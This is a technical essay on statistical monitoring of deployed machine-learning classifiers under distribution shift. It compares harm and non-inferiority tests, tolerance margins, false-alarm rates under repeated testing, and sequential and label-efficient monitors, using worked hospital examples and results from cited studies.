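Before a hospital can test its monitor on past periods in which performance held up, it must decide how much loss it will tolerate. The strictest rule is to tolerate none, as Nguyen and colleagues do in the theory behind D3M. A theory can take the error rates on P and Q as given, but a hospital has to measure them on a limited number of labelled examples.

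Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of inputs, and researchers measure its accuracy on 2,000 labelled examples from P and 2,000 from Q. The difference between the two measured accuracies has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points. If accuracy has not changed, they will still measure some drop about half the time, and a drop of 0.5 points or more about 30% of the time. With a zero margin, the label "benign" or "deteriorating" is then close to random, and a second test set could reverse it. Measuring the difference to within half a point, with 95% confidence, would take about 28,000 labelled examples from each distribution.

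Even with a margin, noise makes losses close to it just as hard to classify. But many harmless shifts hardly change accuracy, so a margin of several standard errors keeps them well below it.

### The same alarms at three margins

The choice of margin also changes a monitor's published error rates. In this invented example, researchers run one monitor on 100 batches from each of five shifts and have enough labels to measure each change in accuracy precisely.

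| Shift | Change in accuracy | Batches with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| New camera | +1 point | 6 |
| New dye | −1 point | 14 |
| Older patients | −2 points | 20 |
| New scanner | −4 points | 45 |
| New hospital | −8 points | 85 |

They then count a shift as deteriorating if the loss exceeds the margin.

| Margin | Deteriorating shifts | TPR | Benign-shift false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Dye, patients, scanner, hospital | 41% | 6% |
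| 3 points | Scanner, hospital | 65% | 13% |
| 5 points | Hospital | 85% | 21% |

The alarms are the same in every row. Raising the margin moves the mildest deteriorating shifts into the benign group. These shifts set off fewer alarms than the other deteriorating shifts but more than the other benign ones, so both rates rise. Researchers who picked the margin after seeing the alarms could therefore choose which rate to make look better. They could make both look better by leaving out the intermediate cases, as Darabi and colleagues did with their radio channels. Without the older patients and the new scanner, the monitor has a true-positive rate of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10%.

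### Reversing the burden of proof

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a new drug is cheaper or gentler than the standard one. They need to show only that it isn't worse by more than a margin, not that it works better. An ordinary test for a difference can't show this, because a small trial may find no significant difference between two very unequal drugs. In a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse by more than the margin, and the researchers accept the drug only if they can reject that hypothesis. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) applies the same test to a prediction model that is simpler or cheaper than its rival.

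For a deployed model, let D be its accuracy on Q minus its accuracy on P, D̂ the estimate of D from labelled data, σ the standard error of that estimate, and m the margin. At the 5% level,

- a harm test raises an alarm if D̂ + 1.64σ < −m;
- a non-inferiority test approves the model if D̂ − 1.64σ ≥ −m.

The performance test that Dolin and colleagues propose is a harm test.

| | Harm test | Non-inferiority test |
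|---|---|---|
| Starting presumption | The loss is within the margin | The loss exceeds the margin |
| Error limited to α | An alarm about an acceptable model | Approval of an unacceptable model |
| Effect of too little data | The model usually stays in use | The model usually lacks approval |

Suppose the margin is 3 points and σ is 2 points. Achieving that σ takes about 225 labelled patches if the tumour classifier is 90% accurate and the hospital knows its source accuracy precisely. The harm test raises an alarm only if the measured loss exceeds 6.3 points. The non-inferiority test approves the classifier only if its measured accuracy is at least 0.3 points higher than before. If the true loss is 6 points, twice the margin, the harm test misses it 56% of the time. If there is no loss, the non-inferiority test withholds approval 56% of the time. With 900 labelled patches, σ falls to 1 point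 and the non-inferiority test approves a classifier with no loss 91% of the time.

The tests can therefore lead to opposite decisions on the same data. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which an updated model's score has fallen by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A developer who releases the update unless a test detects harm will release it 56% of the time, while one who requires proof of non-inferiority will release it less than 0.1% of the time.

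Zhang and colleagues also simulated updates that slightly exceeded the tolerance on one group, with 512 examples per group. The "no detected harm" rule released the harmful update in 93% of trials with one group and 99.7% with 32 groups, because correcting for 32 tests made harm harder to prove. The non-inferiority test released it in under 3% of trials in both cases. But on real digit data, their procedure kept the old model every time, even when an update had improved average accuracy, because they had too few examples to prove that the update was safe.

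### The Suitability Filter

These tests need labels from Q. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) replaces the labels with estimates of whether each prediction is correct. In its setup, a provider has a trained classifier and labelled source data, and a user has only unlabelled data.

1. The provider computes 12 signals from the classifier's output for each input in a labelled holdout set. They include the highest class probability, the entropy, and the gap between the two highest logits (the scores that softmax converts into probabilities).
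2. The provider fits a logistic regression that turns these signals into p_c(x), the estimated probability that the classifier is right about x.
3. The provider averages p_c over a separate source test set and over the user's data. The averages μ_test and μ_user are estimates of accuracy.
4. A one-sided Welch's t-test, which allows the two samples to differ in size and spread, compares them using

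t = (μ_user + m − μ_test) / √(s²_user/n_user + s²_test/n_test),

where s² is the variance of p_c in each sample and n is the sample size. If t is high enough, the verdict is "suitable". Otherwise it is "inconclusive", which can mean that the classifier has deteriorated or that there are too few data to tell.

Pouget and colleagues count a false positive when their filter calls a classifier "suitable" even though it has lost more than m. If a monitor treats every "inconclusive" verdict as an alarm, the same error is a missed deterioration. The filter's false-positive rate is then one minus the monitor's TPR, and the monitor's false alarms are the acceptable classifiers that the filter does not call "suitable".

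#### What the guarantee requires

The t-test limits wrong approvals to α only if p_c is as accurate on the user's data as on the source, on average. Let δ be the average of p_c minus the true accuracy, so that a positive δ means overconfidence. Pouget and colleagues prove that the limit holds, for independent and normally distributed samples, if the provider replaces m with

m′ = m + δ_source − δ_target.

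Suppose the classifier's accuracy falls from 93% to 88% on the user's data, but the estimate for that data is 92%. The measured loss is 1 point instead of 5, so a filter with a 3-point margin will approve the classifier, and more data will only make approval more certain. Correcting the margin for the errors in the two estimates, 0 points for the original data and 4 for the user's, gives 3 + 0 − 4 = −1. The filter now requires estimated accuracy to rise by at least a point. It fell by a point, so the filter correctly rejects the classifier.

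The user needs labels to find δ_target. Pouget and colleagues suggest collecting a small labelled sample from time to time, but any sampling error carries over into the correction. For a classifier with 60% accuracy, 100 labels could leave a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. The correction can also become outdated when the data shift again. Without labels or an assumption about the shift, the guarantee doesn't apply, as the earlier impossibility results imply.

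#### Results on three datasets

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter without this correction, at a margin of zero and α = 0.05, on three datasets from the *WILDS* benchmark. FMoW-WILDS contains satellite images in 62 categories of building and land use, RxRx1-WILDS microscope images of cells after 1,139 genetic treatments, and CivilComments-WILDS online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. They divided the data by year, region, cell type or the social group mentioned in a comment, and used each part in turn as the user's data. In the table, "familiar" parts come from the benchmark's in-distribution data and "new" parts from its shifted data.

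| User's data | Correct verdicts | Wrong approvals among unsuitable cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, familiar | 81.8% | 2.7% | 0.969 |
| FMoW, new | 91.9% | 1.8% | 0.965 |
| RxRx1, familiar | 100% | 0% | 1.000 |
| RxRx1, new | 97.5% | 3.1% | 0.997 |
| CivilComments, familiar | 93.3% | 0.2% | 0.997 |

In the new FMoW data, unsuitable cases outnumbered suitable ones by nearly three to one. At that ratio, the figures in the table imply that the filter withheld approval in about 25% of the suitable cases. That would be its false-positive rate on benign shift if it were used as a monitor, and its TPR would be about 98%. A zero margin makes false alarms likely, because a classifier whose accuracy has not changed lies exactly on the dividing line and should get approval only about 5% of the time.

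Errors depended strongly on the size of the change in accuracy. Across nearly 29,000 experiments on FMoW, the pattern was as follows.

| Accuracy on the user's data, compared with the test data | Share declared suitable |
|---|---|
| More than 3 points lower (8,400 experiments) | 0% |
| Up to 3 points lower | A few wrong approvals |
| Up to 3 points higher | Some approvals wrongly withheld |
| 3 to 6 points higher | Over 80% |
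| More than 6 points higher | 100% |

The perfect record on losses above 3 points is encouraging, but the 29,000 experiments reuse 46 overlapping parts of one dataset and three trained copies of one model. Some losses were also very large. Average accuracy was 33.5% on African images from 2016 and 2017, compared with 51% to 66% on the familiar parts. Each part had at least 666 images, so the results don't show how the filter would do with a batch of 50. On RxRx1, accuracy ranged from 2% to 50% between parts, which made most of the verdicts easy.

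A zero margin also hides the filter's main weakness. Pouget and colleagues found that p_c often overestimated accuracy on the user's data. The overestimate grew as performance fell, but more slowly than the loss itself. A true loss of 8 points might therefore look like 4, which still counts as a loss at a zero margin but passes at a 5-point margin. When they tried a 5-point margin on new FMoW data, poor calibration raised the rate of wrong approvals. The results at zero are therefore weak evidence of how well the filter works at the positive margins most users would want.

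The choice of signals matters less than one might expect, with exceptions. On new FMoW data, using the highest logit alone gave the same share of correct verdicts as using all 12 signals. But when the standard deviation of the logits was the only signal, 81% of the unsuitable cases were approved.

### A test for worse data, without a margin

*Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) proposes D-SOS, a test that doesn't require estimating accuracy. It gives every input an outlier score, such as the model's uncertainty about it, where higher means worse, and checks whether high scores are more common in the new data than in the source data. For each source example, the operator multiplies the share of new examples with a higher score by the square of the share of source examples with a lower score, then averages the results. The squared share acts as a weight. It is 0.25 for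 a source example with a median score and 0.81 for one at the 90th percentile, so changes among ordinary inputs count for less.

If the two samples come from the same distribution, the expected average is 1/12. The operator can set the alarm threshold by permutation, as with deep-kernel MMD. D-SOS raises an alarm only when the average is unusually high, so an improvement that would trigger a KS test does not trigger D-SOS.

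The test has no fixed margin, despite the word "non-negligible" in the paper's title. A small but real increase in the statistic will trigger an alarm if the batch is large enough, so the batch size partly determines what counts as negligible. The operator also can't convert the statistic into lost accuracy without knowing how the scores relate to errors.

In D-SOS, the null hypothesis is that the new data are not worse, so the burden of proof is the opposite of the Suitability Filter's. *Noninferiority Test (D-SOS)*, the documentation for the samesame software package's implementation, nevertheless interprets a large p-value as "noninferior". Its example compares two treatments in 70 patients and gets a p-value of 0.12. The test failed to detect harm, but Zhang and colleagues' calculations show that a small sample can easily produce such a result even when the harm is real.

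### Estimating the accuracy instead

An operator can also estimate accuracy on Q and compare the estimate with any margin. An estimate is more useful than an alarm when the response depends on the size of the loss. For example, one hospital may tolerate a loss of 2 points and another a loss of 5, or an engineer with several faults to repair may want to know which one reduces accuracy the most.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) addresses the choice between repairs. It separates changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the model's inputs, since both can produce the same shift. Its main example is a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because a failed database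 join has replaced their listening counts with zeros, which doesn't make them more likely to leave.

Existing estimators assume either a real change in behaviour or a data error such as a failed join. Leest and colleagues simulated both and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Reweighting the labelled source examples gave an average error of 0.01 for the change in behaviour and 0.16 for the failed join. Assuming that nothing had changed gave a smaller error for the failed join, 0.09. Optimal transport, which matches new inputs to labelled source examples and assumes that the outcomes stayed the same, had an error of 0.05 for the failed join and 0.41 for the change in behaviour.

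One method reproduces both a data fault and a change in population on old records with known labels. If 60% of ages are missing this week, for example, the operator deletes ages from the old records at the same rate and fills the gaps as the live system does. The operator then reweights the records to match the current population on variables that the fault didn't affect, runs the model and counts its errors. Repeating the calculation with the fault repaired estimates how much the repair would reduce errors.

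When the fault was missing values, the average error in estimated accuracy was 1.7 points across 12 benchmark tasks, 1.5 points for loan defaults and 3.0 points for subscribers leaving. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave errors of 3.4, 6.7 and 13.5 points. The estimates are much more accurate than that assumption, but an average error of 3 points is still too large to determine whether a loss exceeds a 3-point margin. For these results, Leest and colleagues assumed that the operator had correctly identified every fault.

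In a simulated 12-week deployment of the subscriber model, the estimates helped to decide which data faults to fix first. In week 6, a failed join affected many users, but fixing it would have gained little, and an error in the payment data mattered more. In week 8, the estimate missed a sharp fall in performance as the share of users leaving nearly doubled. True outcomes took 37 days to arrive, so an operator relying on the estimate would have learned of the fall more than a month late.

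An alarm can work with a much poorer estimator, because it needs only a suitable threshold and a score that tends to rise with error. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses models that predict the size of each error. Even on source data, these models explained less than 30% of the variation in error. With calibrated thresholds, they caught 40% to 90% of the high-error cases after the data shifted, and usually fewer than a quarter of the cases they flagged were false positives. Their raw predictions would have been much harder to justify as an estimate of accuracy.

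An estimate can also look more certain than it is, because its confidence interval shrinks as the batch grows, even if the assumption about the shift is wrong.

### Who should set the margin

Statistics can't determine how much harm is acceptable. Dolin and colleagues would set the margin at the smallest drop that matters clinically. *WATCH* (2025), which describes a monitor for continuous use, likewise calls the line between mild and extreme shifts "problem-specific, and sometimes user-driven".

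A simple calculation can give a starting point. Suppose a hospital will use its classifier on 2,000 more cases before the next review, each extra error costs $500 in repeated work, and replacing the classifier costs $30,000. Replacement pays for itself if the loss of accuracy exceeds

30,000 / (500 × 2,000) = 3 percentage points.

If an average error costs $5,000, because some errors are missed tumours, the margin falls to 0.3 points. The hospital would need about 620 labelled cases at the 3-point margin, and about 62,000 at the 0.3-point margin, for a classifier that is still 90% accurate to have an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test. The hospital will see only 2,000 cases before the review, so no test could show in time that the classifier is within the 0.3-point margin. The hospital would need another safeguard, such as a pathologist's second reading.

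Researchers often let measurement noise influence the margin instead. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, uses 2 points because its comparisons can't detect smaller differences, and advises a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a review. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) sets its margin to at least two standard errors of its baseline. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) justifies a margin of 0.005 AUROC partly by the variation between training runs and partly by arguing that a smaller difference wouldn't matter in practice.

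Setting the threshold at the noise floor is reasonable when researchers compare methods and nobody is at risk. In a hospital, it would let the operator tolerate more harm by collecting fewer labels, because fewer labels mean more noise. If the data are too noisy to detect the smallest loss that would cause unacceptable harm, the operator should report the result as inconclusive.

The vendor shouldn't set the margin alone, because a wide margin saves it the cost of repairs while patients suffer the consequences of the errors. The hospital's clinicians are better placed to judge how serious those errors are, and they could write the margin into the contract before anyone sees the results. They may need several margins, since a missed tumour and a false alarm count equally towards accuracy but do different harm. An average can also hide a large loss in a small group, as when a 3-point drop overall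 is a 30-point drop for a tenth of the patients. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a tolerance for each group and require the model to meet every one.

The contract should also fix the baseline accuracy from which loss is measured. If the hospital compares each year's accuracy with the year before and tolerates a loss of 3 points, the classifier could lose 12 points in four years without exceeding the margin.

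## What happens to the error rates when a monitor runs continuously?

A hospital that has agreed on a margin also has to decide how often to run its monitor. Suppose it tests one batch a day at α = 0.05, and its data don't change for 30 days. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in that time is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%.

The hospital can expect 1.5 false alarms a month, with the first after 20 days on average. At α = 0.10, the level Nguyen and colleagues chose for D3M, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month rises to 96%.

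All the daily tests use the same threshold, so an error in setting it affects every test. A threshold set from 100 calibration batches can have a true daily false-positive rate of 2% to 11%, which makes the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 days 45% to 97%.

Benign shifts make false alarms from repeated testing more likely because the shifts last. The earlier monitor flags a quarter of the batches with a harmless new stain, so if the hospital keeps using the stain, the chance of a false alarm within a week is 87%.

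### How many of the alarms are right

Most alarms can be false even when the false-positive rate is low, because deterioration is rare. Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 batches, of which 900 come from the unchanged source, 80 from benign shifts and 20 from deteriorating shifts. Its monitor has an in-distribution false-positive rate of 5% and a true-positive rate of 80%. The share of alarms that are false depends on the monitor's false-positive rate on benign shifts.

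| | Alarms if the benign-shift rate is 5% | Alarms if it is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 900 unchanged batches | 45 | 45 |
| 80 benign batches | 4 | 48 |
| 20 deteriorating batches | 16 | 16 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 25% | 15% |

The 60% is realistic, since Darabi and colleagues measured that rate for a general detector on harmless radio channels. If a paper reports only the 5% and the 80%, readers cannot tell which column applies to them.

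Stricter calibration on source data can't solve the problem in the second column. Even if unchanged batches never caused an alarm, only 16 of the remaining 64 alarms would be right. If the hospital reduced both false-positive rates to 1% without losing power, 62% of alarms would be right. If only 2 batches in 1,000 were deteriorating instead of 20, about 3% of the alarms in the first column would be right.

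### Thirty days without a shift

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) counted false alarms in simulated 30-day runs on the Adult Income dataset. Each day's batch was a random sample from the reference distribution, so every alarm was false. Singh tried batches of 50 to 500 records and repeated each run with five random seeds.

Three of the five detectors were statistical tests: KS, MMD and least-squares density difference (LSDD), which estimates the squared gap between two probability densities. The fourth was a domain classifier that raised an alarm when its AUROC reached 0.6. The fifth was the population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring. It divides a feature into ten bins and computes

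PSI = Σ (q_b − p_b) ln(q_b/p_b),

where p_b and q_b are the shares of reference and new records in bin b. Singh used the standard industry threshold of 0.2.

The table gives the average number of days, out of 30, with a false alarm.

| Detector | 50 records | 100 | 150 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Domain classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
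| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

PSI fails on small batches because its threshold doesn't depend on the batch size. With ten equal bins and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/m for a batch of m records, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.018 for 500. An operator could avoid the problem by calibrating the threshold on source batches of the same size as the monitored ones.

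The three statistical tests raise suspiciously few false alarms. One test a day at α = 0.05 should produce an average of 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but the averages across all batch sizes are 0.2 for KS and MMD and 0.3 for LSDD.

Singh also applied a Bonferroni correction for the dataset's 14 features and concluded that it substantially reduced false alarms but somewhat lowered sensitivity. The results tables don't support this, because they list identical counts with and without the correction at every batch size. Singh also gives the corrected level as about 0.007, although 0.05/14 is 0.0036. One test a day at 0.007 would produce 0.2 false alarms in 30 days, close to the reported counts, so both sets of results may come from the corrected threshold.

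This correction accounts for the number of features but not the number of days. An operator would also have to divide α by 30 to keep the chance of any false alarm in 30 days to 5%. This would reduce a TPR of 80% at α = 0.05 to about 33%, by the normal approximation used earlier.

Singh measured detection by shifting the age feature by 5 to 20 years, gradually over ten days. With batches of 200, the KS test raised an alarm on 30% of those days for the 5-year shift and 90% for the 20-year shift. MMD raised none. Singh did not measure the error of a deployed model, so these rates count any alarm during the drift as a true positive. But a change in the people in this dataset can be benign, as in the CALD experiments, so we can't tell whether the 90% is a true-positive rate or a false-positive rate on benign shift.

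### Tests that stay valid at every look

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose a test that an operator can check after every new label. To show why an ordinary test is unsuitable for this, they simulated a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and computed a lower bound on the probability of heads, designed to be too high in at most 10% of runs. The bound met this standard when they computed it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recomputed it as more flips came in, it was soon too high at some point in more than 10% of runs.

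Splitting the 10% error allowance among the looks makes the procedure valid again but reduces its power. Each look uses nearly the same data as the one before, and a Bonferroni correction doesn't account for that overlap. Under the better of the two splits that Podkopaev and Ramdas tried, the thirtieth look gets an allowance of only 0.007%.

Their own test concerns the running risk, which is the model's expected loss averaged over the first t deployment inputs. The null hypothesis is that the running risk never exceeds the source risk by more than a tolerance ε.

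1. From labelled source data, compute an upper limit U on the source risk that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
2. After each labelled deployment input, compute a lower limit L_t on the running risk. These limits form a confidence sequence, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ₂ every one of them is correct, however long the monitor runs.
3. Raise an alarm the first time L_t exceeds U + ε.

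A false alarm can occur only if U or one of the L_t is wrong, so the probability of ever raising one is at most δ₁ + δ₂. This guarantee holds for benign shifts as well as unchanged data. It assumes a bounded loss and independent inputs, but nothing about the type of shift.

#### Evidence as winnings

Confidence sequences can seem too good to be true. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a related method that is easier to follow, in which the monitor bets against the claim that the risk is acceptable. It starts with a wealth of 1 and after each label multiplies it by

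1 + λ(z − r),

where z is the loss, r is the highest acceptable risk and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the label arrives. The alarm comes when wealth reaches 1/δ.

Suppose a hospital accepts an error rate of 10% and sets λ = 1 and δ = 0.05. Each mistake by the classifier multiplies wealth by 1.9, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.9. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the bets are fair. The chance that wealth starting at 1 ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs.

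If the error rate rises to 20%, wealth typically grows by about 4.5% per patch and reaches 20 after about 68 labelled patches. If it rises only to 12%, wealth shrinks in the long run because the bets are too large for such a small edge. Even with the best bet size, an alarm would take about 1,400 labelled patches.

#### What the running average can hide

Timans and colleagues test whether the risk exceeds the limit at any time step, while Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether the average risk since monitoring began exceeds it. With the average, a long period of low error can hide a later failure. If a classifier has a 10% error rate for 1,000 patches and 20% from then on, its average error rate doesn't pass 15% until another 1,000 patches have gone by. A monitor of this average with a 5-point margin could not correctly raise an alarm before then, even if it knew every error rate exactly.

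In experiments with labels, the running-risk test separated harmful from harmless changes well. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on MNIST and fed it altered digits in batches of 50, with a margin of 10 percentage points. Only moving the digit within the image consistently triggered alarms, although to a person it looks like the mildest of the alterations they tried. On CIFAR-10, they monitored how often a model's set of candidate labels included the right one. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently did enough harm to trigger an alarm.

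A test that stays valid over time can still fail to distinguish harmful shift from benign shift if its null hypothesis is about the data. A conformal test martingale, for example, tests the claim that all the data come from one distribution. In simulations, it behaved similarly under a slow benign change in class proportions and a slow harmful one. If the harmful shift had happened before monitoring started, it detected nothing, because all the data in the stream came from the same new distribution.

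### Monitoring with estimated errors

The running-risk test needs true labels, though they may arrive late or for only some inputs. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* keeps that test's structure but replaces the true losses with a second model's rough estimates. It uses labelled source data to find a cut-off on these estimates above which most inputs have high true errors, then tracks the share of deployment inputs above the cut-off instead of averaging the estimates.

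Suppose the second model correctly flags 8% of source patches as having high error and falsely flags another 2%. If it flags 18% of patches at the new hospital, the method subtracts the same 2 percentage points and concludes that at least 16% have high error. In practice, the method also allows for sampling error each time it checks.

The subtraction is valid only if false flags are no more common in deployment, averaged over time, than they were on source data. A harmless new stain could break this assumption. If it raised false flags from 2 to 10 percentage points, correct flags would still account for only 8 points of the same 18%. The method's guarantee against false alarms therefore depends on an assumption that the operator can't check without labels.

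Across thousands of simulated shifts in four tabular datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors instead detected 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false.

Base rates explain part of this gap. The researchers called a shift harmful if the same method, given the true errors, would have raised an alarm. By that standard, 41% of the shifts were harmful for the cut-off method but only 17% for the averaging method, so the averaging method had more chances to raise a false alarm. If the overall figures applied equally to all the shifts, the cut-off method would have flagged about 7% of the harmless ones and the averaging method about 9%.

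Natural shifts were harder to detect. The researchers trained an income model for each US state on 2014 census data and applied it to the other states over five years. The cut-off method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 inputs after they began, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. The averaging method detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to models that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled data after deployment. They found that the assumption about false flags failed for classification error when they added increasing noise to images. Their version relies on a weaker assumption, which lets missed errors offset false flags, and it uses the model's uncertainty instead of a second model. It raised no alarm on satellite images where the error rose but remained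 within the margin, and it raised one within 25 steps under severe noise. The weaker assumption still failed throughout the severe-noise test for a model that didn't adapt.

### Adding a few true labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* needs no assumption of this kind, because at each step it uses a few true labels to correct a larger number of synthetic ones. The synthetic labels come from another model, or from the deployed model itself. In its simplest form, the risk estimate is

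synthetic risk on unlabelled inputs + true risk on labelled inputs − synthetic risk on labelled inputs.

Suppose the synthetic labels imply an error rate of 6% on 1,500 unlabelled patches. On 100 labelled patches, they imply 8%, while the true labels give 12%. The estimate is 6 + 12 − 8 = 10%. Errors in the synthetic labels affect the first and last terms equally on average, so they cancel. Bad synthetic labels therefore make the estimate noisier and delay the alarm, but they don't bias it. The labelled patches must be a random sample of the incoming ones. If pathologists labelled only the patches they found suspicious, the correction would be wrong.

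In the main experiments, each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs, and the researchers allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. On CIFAR-10 images with growing noise, the running risk crossed the limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the same kind of test using only the labelled inputs raised one at about step 800. The label-free method of Schirmer and colleagues, which they designed for models that adapt, raised none in the period studied.

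For a language model answering questions that became harder, the limit was crossed at step 280 and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. The alarm came earlier with a better source of synthetic labels, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a small labelling model.

On the images, the method shortened the delay from about 200 steps to 160, which saved roughly 40 labels. That is a modest gain for 15 extra inputs per label. Its main advantage over the label-free methods is that a harmless new stain can't invalidate its guarantee.

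### Measuring delay instead of a rate

In a long stream, the true-positive and false-positive rates stop being useful summaries. A monitor that runs the same test every day will eventually raise an alarm whether or not anything has changed, so both rates approach 100%. Researchers who study streams instead use the average run length, which is the average time until an alarm when no harmful change occurs, and the detection delay, which is the time from the start of a harmful change to the alarm.

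If the daily tests are independent, the average run length is 1/α days and the average delay is 1/TPR days. The table uses these formulas for the monitor with a TPR of 80% at α = 0.05, assuming the deterioration starts suddenly and persists.

| α | False alarm within 30 days | Average run length | TPR on one batch | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 79% | 20 days | 80% | 1.3 days |
| 0.01 | 26% | 100 days | 56% | 1.8 days |
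| 0.0017 | 5% | 600 days | 33% | 3.1 days |

The strictest setting makes false alarms 30 times rarer and adds less than two days of delay, although its TPR alone makes it look almost useless. A hospital might accept the extra delay for a classifier that makes slightly more mistakes, but not for one that misses most tumours.

A limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm is much stricter than a target for the average run length, and it makes detection slower. Schirmer and colleagues therefore suggest using average run length where a late alarm does far more harm than a false one. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to convert their test to this target by starting a new copy at every time step and raising an alarm when any copy does. The average run length is then at least 1/δ. New copies also prevent a long good period from delaying detection, because a copy that starts when the model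 begins to fail doesn't include earlier successes in its average.

With the betting method, the operator can get a similar effect by resetting wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. In the earlier example, setting the alarm to sound at a wealth of 10,000 gives an average run length of at least 10,000 patches. If the error rate then doubles to 20%, the alarm takes about 210 labels to sound, compared with 68 for a threshold of 20.

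An average run length can mislead if a few very long runs dominate it. A monitor that has a 99% chance of a false alarm on the first day, and otherwise raises one after 100,000 days, has an average run length of about 1,000 days. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) uses a similar construction to show that average run length alone is too weak a requirement. The paper also limits the chance of a false alarm in the first m steps to m/A, where A is the alarm threshold. If A is one million, the chance of a false alarm in the first 10,000 steps is at most 1%.

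Detection delay depends on when the change happens, so Cao measures the worst case over all starting times and histories. For a monitor that requests one label every 100 inputs, the worst time is just after a request, when the next label is 99 inputs away.

### When a benign shift uses up the labels

Cao proves that any rule that uses only past labels to decide when to buy new ones has a worst-case delay with two main parts. One is the time needed to gather evidence, and the other is a wait of about 1/b inputs, where b is the share of inputs the labeling budget covers. This wait matters to a hospital that can afford only a few labels, because it gets longer as b gets smaller.

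Inputs can be observed without labels, so Cao uses them to decide when to request labels. The monitor compares the average input in each block of data with the average in the source data. If they differ enough, it requests every label in the next block. A change in the inputs can't trigger an alarm by itself, because only the labels can trigger one.

Cao trained an income classifier on Californian data and applied it to other states. In three states where its error rose above the limit, the input trigger led to an alarm after about 1,100 to 2,000 inputs with a 1% label budget. The best of three rules that used only past labels took about 3.5 times as long. With a 0.2% budget, that rule took 12 to 13 times as long, while the input trigger was only slightly slower.

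The input trigger is of little use under pure concept shift. In a second task, on travel times, Cao raised the error rate without changing the inputs. With a 0.2% budget, the input trigger raised no alarm in 500 runs of 200,000 inputs each. A rule based on past labels failed in only 2 runs, and a hybrid that split the budget between the two methods failed in 49. The hybrid was therefore less reliable than the label-based rule here, but it keeps the input trigger's speed on other shifts.

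In the travel-time task, the shift from California to Alaska was benign, because the inputs changed but the error rate fell slightly, from 30.9% to 29.0%. None of the eight monitors that Cao tested raised an alarm in any of 500 runs, at any of three label budgets. By the usual measure, their false-positive rate on this shift was zero.

Yet the input trigger requested about 99.98% of the labels, because the inputs continued to look different from California's and the method did not limit labeling after a shift. For 200,000 inputs, a 1% budget would allow about 2,000 labels, but the monitor requested nearly all 200,000. At one minute per label, confirming that the model was fine would take more than 3,300 hours, which an evaluation that counted only alarms would not measure.

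One remedy is to accept the new inputs as normal once enough labels show that the error is within the limit. Cao tried this on the income classifier in Washington, DC, where the inputs had shifted about as much as in South Dakota but the error had fallen from 17.1% to 14.9%. The monitor obtained more than 99.7% of the labels there with the original trigger and about 2% with the revised one, mostly before it had adapted. In the harmful shifts Cao tested, both triggers raised alarms at the same times.
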